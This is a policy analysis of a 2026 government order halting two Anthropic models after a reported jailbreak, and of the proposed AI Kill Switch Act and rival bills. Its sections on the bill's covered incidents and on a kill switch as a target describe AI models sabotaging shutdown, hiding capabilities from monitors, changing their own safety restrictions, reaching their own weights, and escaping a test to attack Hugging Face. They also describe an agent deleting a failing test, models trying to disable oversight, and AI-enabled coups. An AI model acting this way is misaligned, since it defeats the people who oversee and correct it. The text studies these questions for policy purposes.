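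Anthropic said its classifiers block many requests that are probably harmless, to leave a margin for error. It said the Amazon researchers had got responses to some requests within this margin but had not reached the dangerous abilities the classifiers are meant to block.

The comparison is good evidence about the examples in Amazon's report, since an attacker could have obtained the same help from models that stayed online. It is weaker evidence about what else the technique might have gotten a model to do, because getting a model to find easy flaws doesn't show that it would refuse to find hard ones. Anthropic also ran the comparison itself and, with an initial public offering ahead, had a financial interest in the result.

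The government published no technical findings that could be used to check either account. Jeffrey Kessler heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls for the Commerce Department. He told a House committee in July that the order rested on "our evaluation of the risks" and not on a phone call (S&P Global, 2026). When members asked whether his bureau had done that evaluation, he pointed to the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Anthropic says the center's researchers tested its safeguards before and after it improved them, and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If that is accurate, it weakens the government's case, but it does not show what the center advised on June 12.

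The two sides also disagree about how Anthropic behaved. A senior official accused it of "recklessness" and told Fox Business that Anthropic had described its chief executive, Dario Amodei, as unreachable at a wellness retreat. The source close to the company denied there was a retreat and said executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes and never refused to fix anything. The accounts are partly compatible, because a company can be willing to repair a flaw and still decline to withdraw a product within 90 minutes without being given details.

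On the day of the order, an official gave Axios a different reason (*Scoop*, 2026). The official said the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own national security systems, which might take a few weeks. This would explain why Lutnick included Mythos 5, which had few safeguards to bypass. It also implies that Anthropic could not get the models restarted just by retraining a classifier, because the government had to secure its own networks first.

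### Whether remote use of a model is an export

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which the Bureau of Industry and Security can send to tell a single company that it needs a license for a particular export. The requirement takes effect immediately, without the public notice and comment that a new regulation usually needs. The bureau sent one to Nvidia in August 2022 to restrict sales of certain AI chips to China and Russia, according to *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a survey of laws the government might use to regulate AI.

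Bloomberg published Lutnick's letter on June 16, which made clear the legal authorities he was relying on. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two. One is a regulation that lets the bureau require a license when an item might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. The other is a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.

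The order covered foreigners inside the United States because of the "deemed export" rule, which treats releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner on US soil as sending it to that person's home country. For example, showing a foreign engineer a secret chip design is a deemed export. Model weights fit the rule fairly well, since they are the technology itself.

Ordinary users, however, never receive the weights. They send prompts to a model that stays on the company's servers, and get answers back. Mayer Brown notes that the bureau itself advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export if it transfers no technology or source code. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act to bring such use under export controls, which suggests that existing law did not already cover it.

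The first of the government's two possible answers is distillation, in which a rival asks a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the replies, gradually extracting some of the original's abilities. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this answer weak, because the deemed-export rule excludes object code, the machine-readable form of a program, even though skilled engineers can laboriously reconstruct the source code from it. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation should not turn access to a model into a release.

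Rozenshtein suggests that giving a foreigner a model's answer might be an export. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use controlled items, which include tools for cyberattacks, and a model's answer could contain such information. But Lutnick put the license requirement on the models themselves, without naming any dangerous category of output or any controlled item the outputs would help someone build.

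Even if remote use is an export, the order was much broader than the danger the government cited. The government used a rule about the intelligence services of a few countries to ban every foreign user, including a Canadian accountant or a British hospital. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the government a factual basis for concern, but calls a worldwide requirement on these grounds "without precedent".

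On June 23 Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order, arguing among other things that Lutnick had exceeded his powers. Lutnick lifted the controls a week later, but the government still claimed the authority to impose them. In July, Kessler told the House committee that AI companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal".

Export law would be a poor tool for shutting down AI even if courts accepted that use of it. If Anthropic had been able to verify nationality, every American user would have kept access to both models. The order also let Anthropic's American employees keep running them in-house. An official who suspected a loss of control would need to stop all inference, whoever the users were.

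### Executive Order 14,409 and the delay of GPT-5.6

A week before the two models came out, President Donald Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary arrangement for examining powerful models before release. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models had strong enough hacking abilities to qualify. Developers could then give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before releasing it to other trusted partners, and work with officials to choose those partners.

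The order does not authorize anyone to halt a model. Section 3 states that it does not authorize any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. But that sentence limits only how officials can interpret section 3, and section 5 leaves agencies' other legal powers intact. Ten days after the order, Lutnick used one of those powers to impose a license requirement.

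Sources told Fox Business that the government had described Fable 5 to Anthropic as the first test of the new order. Anthropic had let the government test the safeguards in the weeks before launch, so it had already done some of what the order asks. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that a voluntary scheme leaves gaps if developers decline to take part. Kessler's testimony suggests how the government might fill them. When a member asked what would make the next company come forward, he mentioned his bureau's tools.

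OpenAI cooperated without receiving a letter. On June 26, the day Lutnick partly cleared Mythos 5, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies that the government had approved, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* reports that two White House offices, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science policy, had raised concerns. OpenAI had tested the model and rated it below its "Critical" threshold for cyberattack capability. In attacks on two web browsers, the model found the beginnings of an exploit but did not produce a working one.

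OpenAI described the delay, which ended in July, as voluntary but said such a process should not become the "long-term default". Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, quote critics who saw the process as an improvised licensing system with no published criteria and no appeal. Informal requests like this one are harder to challenge than an order. A customer left off the approved list would have had no letter to challenge in court, and OpenAI had little reason to sue over something it had agreed to.

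### The order on the six points

| Point | What happened in June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Holder | The commerce secretary decided, and no other department had to agree |
| Trigger | Lutnick cited a risk of foreign military-intelligence use but published no standard for judging it |
| Execution | Anthropic withdrew both models itself within hours, under threat of penalties |
| Duration | "Until further notice", which turned out to be 18 days |
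| Review | Lutnick provided no appeal, and a customer sued on day 11 |
| Restart | Anthropic and the government negotiated, with no conditions published in advance |

The government did well on speed. Anthropic took the models offline within hours, as an official with evidence of a real emergency would want. The shutdown was also reversible, because Anthropic kept the weights and could restore both models almost as soon as the controls ended.

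The same department tested the model, judged the danger and issued the order, a combination that Ferejohn and Pasquino warn against. Kessler confirmed that the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary license applications, did not have to approve the order. On June 18, two House members from each party sent Lutnick a letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked whether he had skipped an interagency and public process that the 2018 act requires before the department controls an emerging technology. They also asked what evidence he had, what would persuade him to lift the order and who would make that decision.

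Court review was a weak check. The Export Control Reform Act exempts most export-control decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the usual law for challenging agencies, so a challenger has to show something such as a breach of the Constitution or of the export control act itself. The order grounding the 737 MAX was open-ended, like Lutnick's letter, but it came with public reasons and a route to review. Lutnick could have added reasons, an expiry date and restart conditions to his letter without new legislation.

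Anthropic got its models back partly by fixing the flaw. It trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time but wrongly flags more routine coding requests. It also promised the government expanded early access to future models, staff for joint research and a share of its computing power. Anthropic presented these promises as an extension of earlier cooperation, and some may be worthwhile, but they have little to do with whether Fable 5 was safe to switch back on. An authority that sets its restart conditions in private can use a halt to obtain concessions it could not otherwise demand. Written conditions, limited to the danger that justified the halt, would make that harder.

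In its June 12 statement, Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Days earlier, Amodei had proposed a power to block models that outside assessors found unacceptably risky, with protection against political favoritism. Members of Congress have since introduced several bills on the subject, including the AI Kill Switch Act.

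Such a law would need a trigger, and Anthropic has begun drafting a possible one with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. They would score a jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use and how easily someone could learn it. If Anthropic's tests are right, the Amazon jailbreak would score very low on the first measure. A regulator could use a similar scale but would have to do the scoring itself, because a developer that graded its own jailbreaks could score them low to keep its model online.

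### The supply-chain-risk dispute

Suspicion about the June order came partly from an earlier dispute, in which Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. In February, Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused the company of endangering national security, and on March 3 Hegseth designated it a "supply chain risk". The designation allowed the Pentagon to remove Claude, Anthropic's family of models, from its systems and to bar contractors from using it in defense work.

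Hegseth relied on two procurement laws, which sent the dispute to two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin issued a preliminary injunction on March 26 (O'Keefe, 2026, *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*). On August 27 she ruled for Anthropic on all but one of its claims, finding that the designation was unconstitutional retaliation based on an "empty invocation of national security". She also found no meaningful security threat in the company's products (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*).

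The federal appeals court in Washington, which heard the challenge under the second law, reached the opposite conclusion on September 25 by two votes to one. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an analysis by a technology trade association that opposes the ruling, describes the disagreement. The law defines a supply chain risk in terms of acts such as sabotaging or manipulating a system. The majority, which stressed deference to the Pentagon on national security, held that such acts need not involve bad intent. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress meant to target deceptive, subversive acts. She warned that under the majority's reading, a contractor becomes a risk simply by enforcing contract terms that the Pentagon considers too restrictive.

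Anthropic asked the full court on October 13 to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling exposes companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The request was still pending on November 20, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably agree. Unless the court agrees, the Pentagon can keep excluding Claude.

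The California case is encouraging because a judge examined the government's motive and rejected its explanation. But the preliminary injunction came 23 days after the designation, and the whole June halt lasted 18 days, so a court working at that speed would not have returned Fable 5 to its users any sooner. The appeals court's deference also suggests that a halt order citing secret security evidence would be hard to overturn.

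### Whether the government singled out Anthropic

Rozenshtein reported on June 15 that the government had no plans to control other models with similar hacking abilities. GPT-5.5 stayed online, though Anthropic said it could reproduce everything in Amazon's report. Hegseth publicly celebrated the order, writing that each day proved the Pentagon right to have expelled Anthropic from its building "forever".

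Other facts suggest the order was not a vendetta. Researchers at one of Anthropic's investors made the original complaint. The Commerce Department, not the Pentagon, issued the order and lifted it less than three weeks later. The government also asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 over similar concerns, although that was a request, not an order, and came before general release.

The evidence does not show why Lutnick acted. The House members asked him whether he had tested every comparable model against the same standard, and a published answer would help settle this. If a standard is set before an order is issued, anyone can check whether a rival's model also met it. Otherwise, outsiders can't easily tell a well-founded order from a spiteful one, and an honest official has no good way to prove that his was well founded.

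### Selective shutdown as a political weapon

A government with a general power to halt AI could go beyond punishing one company and switch off every advanced AI system except its own, which would be a greater abuse. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) explains how such an advantage could help a small group seize power. Coups have always needed the cooperation of many soldiers and officials. The paper argues that leaders could replace those people with AI systems loyal only to the leaders, insiders at an AI company could build secret loyalties into its models, or a few people could gain exclusive access to superhuman abilities in fields such as hacking, strategy and weapons design.

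A selective halt would give the government exclusive access to advanced AI even if its model were no better than anyone else's, because nobody else could run one. Legislators, courts and journalists would lose the AI tools they might use to uncover a plot, and companies would lose the ones defending their networks. O'Keefe adds that human employees restrain the executive because they can refuse illegal orders and fear prosecution, while an obedient AI system would do neither. In Seoul in 2024, officers who stalled gave the National Assembly time to vote, which an AI system in their place would have done only if it had been built to refuse orders.

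The partial clearance in June was a mild version of this structure. For four days, Mythos 5 was restored only to organizations on a government list, which included federal agencies and could be changed by Lutnick at any time. The controls still applied only to foreigners, but in practice Anthropic's other American partners had to wait too. Lutnick apparently meant to help people who defend critical systems, and nobody has suggested a plot. But an official with worse intentions could use the same kind of list to give a model to allies and withhold it from opponents.

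Defenders of a government shutdown power can reply that private control has the same defect. A developer can already cut off every customer, including the government, and keep its best model running in-house. The appeals court majority took a related worry seriously. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas as saying the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude so it would not perform national security functions. Davidson and colleagues also treat the leaders of AI companies as possible plotters, so their argument does not favor leaving shutdown authority with developers alone.

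The reply is right that neither side can safely hold the shutdown power alone. But a national authority could switch off every developer's models at once, while Anthropic can switch off only its own. In June, Anthropic's customers could move to a competitor's models. Competition would protect customers much less if one developer moved far ahead of the rest.

One safeguard would be to apply every halt to the government's own use, so that an official who ordered one would lose the model too. Without exemptions, this rule would also have kept Mythos 5 from the hospitals, utilities and agencies that needed it to repair their software. A court or an independent board, rather than the official who ordered the halt, could approve exemptions, each limited to a stated defensive use.

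## The AI Kill Switch Act and its rivals in Congress

The AI Kill Switch Act would give the US government an explicit power to stop a frontier model, so officials would not have to rely on export law to do so. Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it as H.R. 9917 on July 23, 2026.

The text Lieu published is a draft dated July 13, and the introduced version could differ in detail. Any amendment by mid-September would have come from a committee. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the 11 AI bills that committees approved had reached the House floor.

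### Which companies and models it covers

The bill applies to companies that run a covered model or a system built on one, offer the model to others through a hosted service or similar channel, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. A cloud company that resells another firm's model could meet all three conditions, but a laboratory that kept a powerful model for its own use would not meet the second.

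The revenue test doesn't specify whether it applies to each model separately or to a company's models together. If it applies to each model, every model is exempt in the year of its release, because it earned nothing the year before. Fable 5 would have been exempt in June 2026. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) takes the test to mean a company's total revenue from such technology, which is probably what the sponsors intended, but a company fighting an order would argue that the test applies to each model.

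The bill does not cover models whose weights anyone can download. *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) quotes Lieu calling these models "a difficult problem", because people can change them however they want after release.

The Homeland Security secretary would have to revise the definitions of a covered company and a covered model within 90 days and then every year. This would let the law keep up with the technology, but the official who issues halt orders would also decide which companies can receive them.

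### What $100 million of computing buys

A model is covered if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at prevailing US cloud prices. In December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that the company had trained most of that year's Claude models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, or individual calculations. Some of those models had advanced the frontier. Whether the bill would cover them depends on the price of computing:

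cost = operations × hourly price per chip ÷ (peak operations per second × share of peak achieved × 3,600)

Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic. If training achieves 40 percent of that speed, each chip performs 1.44 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour, so 10²⁶ operations take about 69 million chip-hours. At a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, that costs about $139 million. Using 8-bit arithmetic roughly doubles the speed and halves the cost.

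| Assumptions (40 percent of peak speed) | Cost of 10²⁶ operations | Operations that $100 million buys |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit arithmetic, $2 an hour | $139 million | 7.2 × 10²⁵ |
| 16-bit arithmetic, $3 an hour | $208 million | 4.8 × 10²⁵ |
| 8-bit arithmetic, $2 an hour | $69 million | 1.4 × 10²⁶ |

Training a model with half of 10²⁶ operations would cost $69 million, $104 million or $35 million on the same assumptions. Several of the year's Claude models could therefore fall outside the bill. The secretary could bring some of them under it by counting everything that went into developing a model, including failed experiments and the computing used to generate training data.

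Falling prices would instead remove models from coverage. If the rental price dropped from $2 to $1.40 an hour, the model in the first row would cost $97 million and would no longer be covered, though it would be just as dangerous. Kaplan also wrote that better algorithms have contributed more than computing power to recent gains in capability. If that continues, a spending threshold will miss a growing number of dangerous models unless the secretary adds a test of what a model can do. Adding one would not require a new law, because under the bill the secretary must already consider capabilities in the yearly revision.

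### What developers would have to build

Covered companies would have to be able to stop inference, end all user access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the model down. When writing the detailed rules, the secretary would also have to consider requiring milder measures, such as slowing the model, disabling one capability, or moving customers to a backup system or an earlier version. The secretary would act through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect the country's networks and utilities.

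The mandatory rules are due within 90 days of the bill becoming law, but CISA has 180 days to publish its voluntary standards for how to shut a model down. Companies could therefore have to build the shutdown mechanism before they see the government's advice on building it.

The power over individual accounts has received too little attention. After an incident, the secretary could order a company to cut off a user the secretary had identified as likely to break the law or the company's terms of service. Only the company could appeal, so the user would have to rely on the company to do so or find other grounds to sue.

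### Four kinds of incident

The secretary could issue an order only after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. The U.S. House of Representatives bill defines four kinds:

- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut down a model;
- conduct by a model that its developer or operator did not intend and that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage;
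- concealment by a model of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- a loss-of-control scenario, in which a model pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend, for example by changing its own safety restrictions or gaining unauthorized access to its own weights.

Only the second kind requires any harm. The others are warning signs, so the secretary could act before a catastrophe, whereas Ackerman's trigger would require waiting for one. But they have no minimum severity. A coding agent that deletes a failing test instead of fixing the program is pursuing a goal its operator did not intend, which counts as a loss-of-control scenario on a literal reading.

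The bill's emergency power requires a past incident, so a prediction that one is about to happen would not be enough. Some supporters describe a broader power than the text gives. In Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026), Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation says the bill would let the government act when a deployed system "poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm". In the bill, credible risk appears only in the passage on the graduated measures that companies might have to be able to take.

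Companies would have 15 days to report an incident after learning of it, which is a long time for a law meant for emergencies. A secretary who relied on these reports might first hear of a loss of control two weeks after the company did.

### Testing the trigger on two events

The first event is the attack on Hugging Face by models that had escaped an OpenAI test. Under the bill, an incident counts only if it happens "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system in a controlled environment to find its flaws. The exclusion is sensible because, without it, a developer that caught a model hiding a capability during a test could receive a halt order as a result.

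The government could argue that the environment was no longer controlled once the models had left it, so the attack counts under the bill. OpenAI could reply that the models were still in "other structured testing", a phrase the bill does not define. If a model had not yet gone on sale, OpenAI could add that the bill covers only technology that a company offers to others. Lieu's office says the bill addresses this incident, but a court would start with the text. Congress could fix the first problem by adding a sentence that ends the exclusion when a system affects anything outside the test environment.

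The second event is the reported bypass of Fable 5's safeguards that led to the June order. The model did what the researchers asked and did not resist a shutdown or hide anything. If the bypass had caused no harm, the closest category would be loss of control, since Anthropic did not intend Fable 5 to write exploits. But that reading would make every successful jailbreak a loss of control, and the researchers' work would probably count as structured testing anyway.

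On the better reading, the secretary could not have issued the June order under this bill, although Lieu's office presents the bill as a response to that episode also, saying the Commerce Department had to "awkwardly use an export law". If Congress wants the bill to cover a dangerous capability that has weak safeguards, it needs to add a fifth kind of incident. The bill also doesn't limit export controls, so a commerce secretary could send Anthropic the same letter again even if Homeland Security found no covered incident.

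### From the order to the court

Before issuing an order, the Homeland Security secretary would have to consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, who could object but not block the order. The order could then be appealed.

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| Hour 0 | The secretary issues the order. The company must preserve the weights and telemetry, notify users and confirm compliance "as soon as practicable". |
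| Hour 48 | The company's time to ask the secretary to reconsider runs out. Asking does not suspend the order. |
| Day 7 | The secretary's five days to answer run out, if the company petitioned at the last moment. Silence counts as refusal. |
| Day 60 | The company's time to petition the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, runs out. |

The official who issued the order would also decide the first appeal and could reject it by doing nothing. Judges usually want to know why an agency acted, so a rejection without reasons would leave the court with little to review. The bill does not require a company to wait for the secretary's answer before going to court, so a well-prepared developer would probably file within hours and ask the judges to suspend the order.

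The bill sets no deadline for the court. In the supply-chain dispute, the same court ruled more than six months after the Pentagon's designation. A developer could lose most of its customers in that time even if it eventually won.

A company that disobeyed an order could face a penalty of up to $20 million a day, after notice and a chance for a hearing. The maximum penalty would ruin the smallest covered company, which earns about $1.4 million a day from its models. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue, or about $137 million a day, could afford to pay it and keep the model running. The attorney general could ask a court to force compliance, but that might take days.

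Another clause weakens the penalties further by not counting a technical defect as a violation if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. A developer whose shutdown mechanism failed during an emergency could argue that it had a month to repair the mechanism.

### What the bill leaves out

An order under the bill would never expire, so the secretary could keep a model off without renewing the order or showing that the danger remained. Emergency orders under the Clean Air Act, by contrast, lapse after 60 days unless the government sues.

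The bill also sets no conditions for restarting a model. As in June, a developer could fix the flaw and still not know what evidence the government wanted or who would assess it.

Congress would have no special vote to end an order. The secretary would have to send Congress a report on the incident and the actions ordered, but the bill sets no deadline, so the report could arrive after the model was running again. Nonpublic information that companies submit would be exempt from disclosure under public-records laws. This exemption protects trade secrets and details an attacker could use, but it makes a prompt report to Congress more important, because journalists and customers might have no other way to learn why the model stopped.

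None of this would be hard to add. An order could expire after 30 days unless a court extended it. The bill could also require the secretary to report to Congress within two days and state the conditions for restarting the model within a week. For long halts, consent could replace consultation. The secretary could halt a model for 48 hours without anyone else's agreement, but would need one of the other two officials to agree to extend the halt. The president appoints all three, so this rule would guard better against one official's mistake than against pressure from the White House.

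### A switch as a target

A law that requires shutdown mechanisms could give attackers something valuable to capture. The Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) raises this objection. It opens with a scenario in which an AI has disabled air traffic control across the country, is attacking the electricity grid, and has changed the passwords on its own servers to lock out the people trying to stop it.

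To work in that scenario, a shutdown mechanism would have to sit outside the controls the AI had captured, with its own credentials and its own route to the machines. Attackers could steal those credentials too, and if hospitals and network defenders depended on the same model, the thief could cut them all off at once. A hostile AI could also use the switch to shut down the AI systems defending a network.

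It is less clear how much the bill would add to this danger. The secretary would send an order and the company's own staff would carry it out, so the government would not have a remote switch. Companies that host their models can already cut off every customer, as Anthropic did in June, so an intruder with enough access could do the same today. The bill would add to the danger if it made companies build faster controls, or pushed them all toward the same design, so that one flaw could be used against several companies. CISA would also have to publish its shutdown standards on a public website, where attackers could study them.

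An attacker without access to the switch might still trigger a shutdown by planting false logs. The logs could make a model appear to have hidden its actions from a monitor, which is a covered incident. The secretary might then order the halt, and the model would stay off while the company appealed.

Supporters have not fully answered this objection. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network argues that "brakes are the reason cars go fast", meaning that developers that can shut down their agents will win customers and enter riskier markets. This answers the complaint that the bill would slow the industry, but not the concern about intruders. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with extreme risks, comes closer. He points out that in controlled tests, advanced models have tried to disable their own oversight and copy themselves to outside servers, so having no reliable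 switch is also dangerous.

For models that run on a company's own servers, Chaudhry's argument is the stronger one, because most of the vulnerability already exists and the bill would add a duty to keep the controls working. The bill should also require companies to secure them. It does not require them to authenticate an order or to have two people carry it out, as nuclear launch procedures do. The objection would be stronger against a law that put switches in every data center or let officials operate them remotely.

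### Harm to users and vague triggers

Stopping a widely used model can hurt people who had nothing to do with the incident. TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) raises this concern for businesses that depend on such models. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), a briefing from a Georgetown University research center, notes that broader shutdowns tend to do more collateral damage. It advises officials to identify the source of an incident, the least disruptive measure that would stop it, who controls that measure and how to verify that it worked. Blocking a few accounts or network addresses might stop a malicious customer, but an escaped agent might require several broader measures at once.

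The sponsors answer that the response would be graduated. An order would have to be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident, so a minor incident should not lead to a full shutdown. But that wording does not cover the harm the order itself would do. The secretary must consider disruption to critical infrastructure when writing the rules, but not when issuing an order. Adding harm to users to the proportionality test would fix this omission.

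The secretary might also be unable to choose the least disruptive measure, because an order could go only to the covered company involved in the incident. If an escaped agent was running on another firm's computers, that firm might be the intervention owner, the party able to stop the agent, but the bill would give the secretary no power over the firm unless it was also a covered company. In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) similarly criticize current US proposals for concentrating on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how to stop it.

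Klaassen and Frazier's objection that nobody has settled the terms of a kill switch applies only partly to this bill. The bill specifies who would give the order and lists the available measures, though it leaves the choice among them to the secretary. It is weakest on when an order would be justified. Nobody has a dependable way to establish a model's "intention", and "high-stakes context" could cover a bank transfer or a surgical robot. This vagueness would be less worrying if the secretary could only slow a service for a day, but a finding under these terms could support a complete and indefinite shutdown.

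Lieu argues that his bill would not hinder innovation. "We don't slow down how they build their models," he told CNBC, comparing the bill to crash testing for cars. His office cites a poll by the AI Policy Institute in which 86 percent of voters supported requiring companies to maintain a shutdown capability. That is strong support for the first half of the bill, but the question was about the capability, and a voter could favor that while objecting to one cabinet official having the power to order its use.

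Foreign users have a separate grievance, since the bill gives them no say in a decision that could cut off their access. Politico reported that Secretary of State Marco Rubio had asked US diplomats to push back on talk of an American "kill switch" just before the sponsors introduced the AI Kill Switch Act.

### Written findings and deadlines

On the day the bill was introduced, Martijn Rasser, a technology policy specialist at the Special Competitive Studies Project, a research group, proposed a more constrained power. In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (2026), he argues that Congress has to create both an agency able to test claims that a model is dangerous and a legal power to act on its findings. The agency is needed so that officials don't act on claims nobody has checked, and the legal power so that they don't have to resort to export law again.

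Rasser's agency would have 72 hours to examine a credible report of an acute threat. It could then issue a temporary order suited to the danger. For a narrow jailbreak, the developer might only have to patch the flaw and monitor use. If users could bypass the safeguards on a high-risk capability, the agency could restrict access until the developer fixed them. An outside evaluator would have to validate the finding, and the agency would have to issue a written determination within 30 days. If the agency missed a deadline, the order would lapse. Courts could review the result, and the government would bear the burden of proof throughout.

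This reverses the default in Lieu and Moran's bill, under which the model stays off if the government says nothing. Rasser's rule would make officials do the work promptly and would stop a spiteful order from lasting through neglect. But the order could lapse and return a model to service while evaluators were still investigating. When loss of control is suspected, a court should be able to extend the order if the agency shows that it has worked diligently and still cannot rule out the danger.

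The 72-hour review is also slow for an agent that is already attacking other computers, which might need to be stopped within minutes. Rasser answers the opposite complaint, that three days is too short to test a frontier model, by arguing that the agency would be checking one specific claim against results it already had from a 30-day review before release. That argument is persuasive for a jailbreak, which testers can try to reproduce, but less so for an unfamiliar failure. Congress could combine the two approaches by allowing an immediate 72-hour halt while the agency reviews the claim.

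Rasser would build the agency from the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which has completed more than 40 evaluations. He puts its staff at roughly 30 and its total funding since 2024 at about $30 million, and cites an estimate that a properly equipped center would cost $84 million a year. The commerce secretary can now dismiss the center's head at will. Fixed, staggered terms and protected funding would make it harder for a secretary to get the finding he wanted.

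An explicit law would help the government too. Under the major questions doctrine, courts expect clear authorization from Congress before an agency claims a power of great economic or political importance. The customer that sued over the June order relied on this doctrine, and a statutory emergency power would largely remove that argument. Lieu and Moran's bill would do this just as well as Rasser's scheme.

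### The rival bills

By early December, members of Congress had proposed three broader bills that would give the Commerce Department the power to block dangerous models. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), under all three a new regulator in the department would set up an evaluation system for advanced AI. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would instead have Congress impose the stop itself.

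| Bill | Who could stop a model | When |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland Security secretary | After a covered incident |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Commerce secretary | In an emergency, or before release if the model seems unacceptably dangerous |
| MONITOR Act | The new regulator | Before release, by withholding approval |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | The government, through the new regulatory system | When it finds a model dangerous |
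| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Congress, by law | From the start, for whole categories of AI development |

The SAFE AI Act is the closest to Lieu and Moran's bill, but it would let the commerce secretary stop a model before anything had gone wrong. Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) describes an emergency authority for models that "pose a serious and immediate danger", which could perhaps include a model with a newly discovered jailbreak. That authority would have fitted the June case better. However, the secretary would have to predict harm, and outsiders find a prediction harder to check than a past event.

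The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used or released them. This would give the commerce secretary much better evidence than Lutnick published in June. But Hashim and colleagues point out that the emergency power would begin almost immediately, while most of the other measures would take 18 months. In the meantime, the secretary could halt models without most of the testing system meant to inform the decision. Delaying the emergency power would also leave a gap, so it would be better to make any order issued before the evaluators were in place expire quickly.

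Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a developer to obtain approval before releasing an advanced model. The regulator could block a release by withholding approval, so delays would tend to keep safe models off the market. That mistake does less harm than withdrawing a model already in use. Licensing can still miss dangers that appear only after millions of people start using a model, and the government would need the power to halt a model in service to address them.

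Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards, which makes it the least prescriptive of the three. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, Republican Jay Obernolte co-led the original version, which had four cosponsors from both parties. Obernolte had not formally joined the revised bill by December. Without a binding standard, a developer might struggle to predict what would lead to a block, and a court would have less to measure the decision against.

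The bills differ on who decides that a model is dangerous and who orders it halted. Under the SAFE AI Act, the Commerce Department would both test the model and order the halt, the same combination that caused suspicion in June. The MONITOR and FRONTIER acts would rely on independent organizations for testing, which would make it harder for an official to invent a danger. Those organizations would also need protection from the developers, particularly if the developers chose and paid them. The AI Kill Switch Act would give the power to order a halt to a different department from the one that houses the government's main AI testers, but the Homeland Security secretary would decide whether a model is dangerous and would not need the testers' agreement.

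Provisions for judicial review may matter as much as the choice of department. The SAFE AI Act's sponsors promise "due process". A developer blocked under any of the three Commerce Department bills could ordinarily sue under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets judges set aside arbitrary decisions. Congress could, however, exempt the new power, as it did most export controls. Deadlines for the court and a requirement to publish reasons would make the right to sue more useful during a halt lasting weeks.

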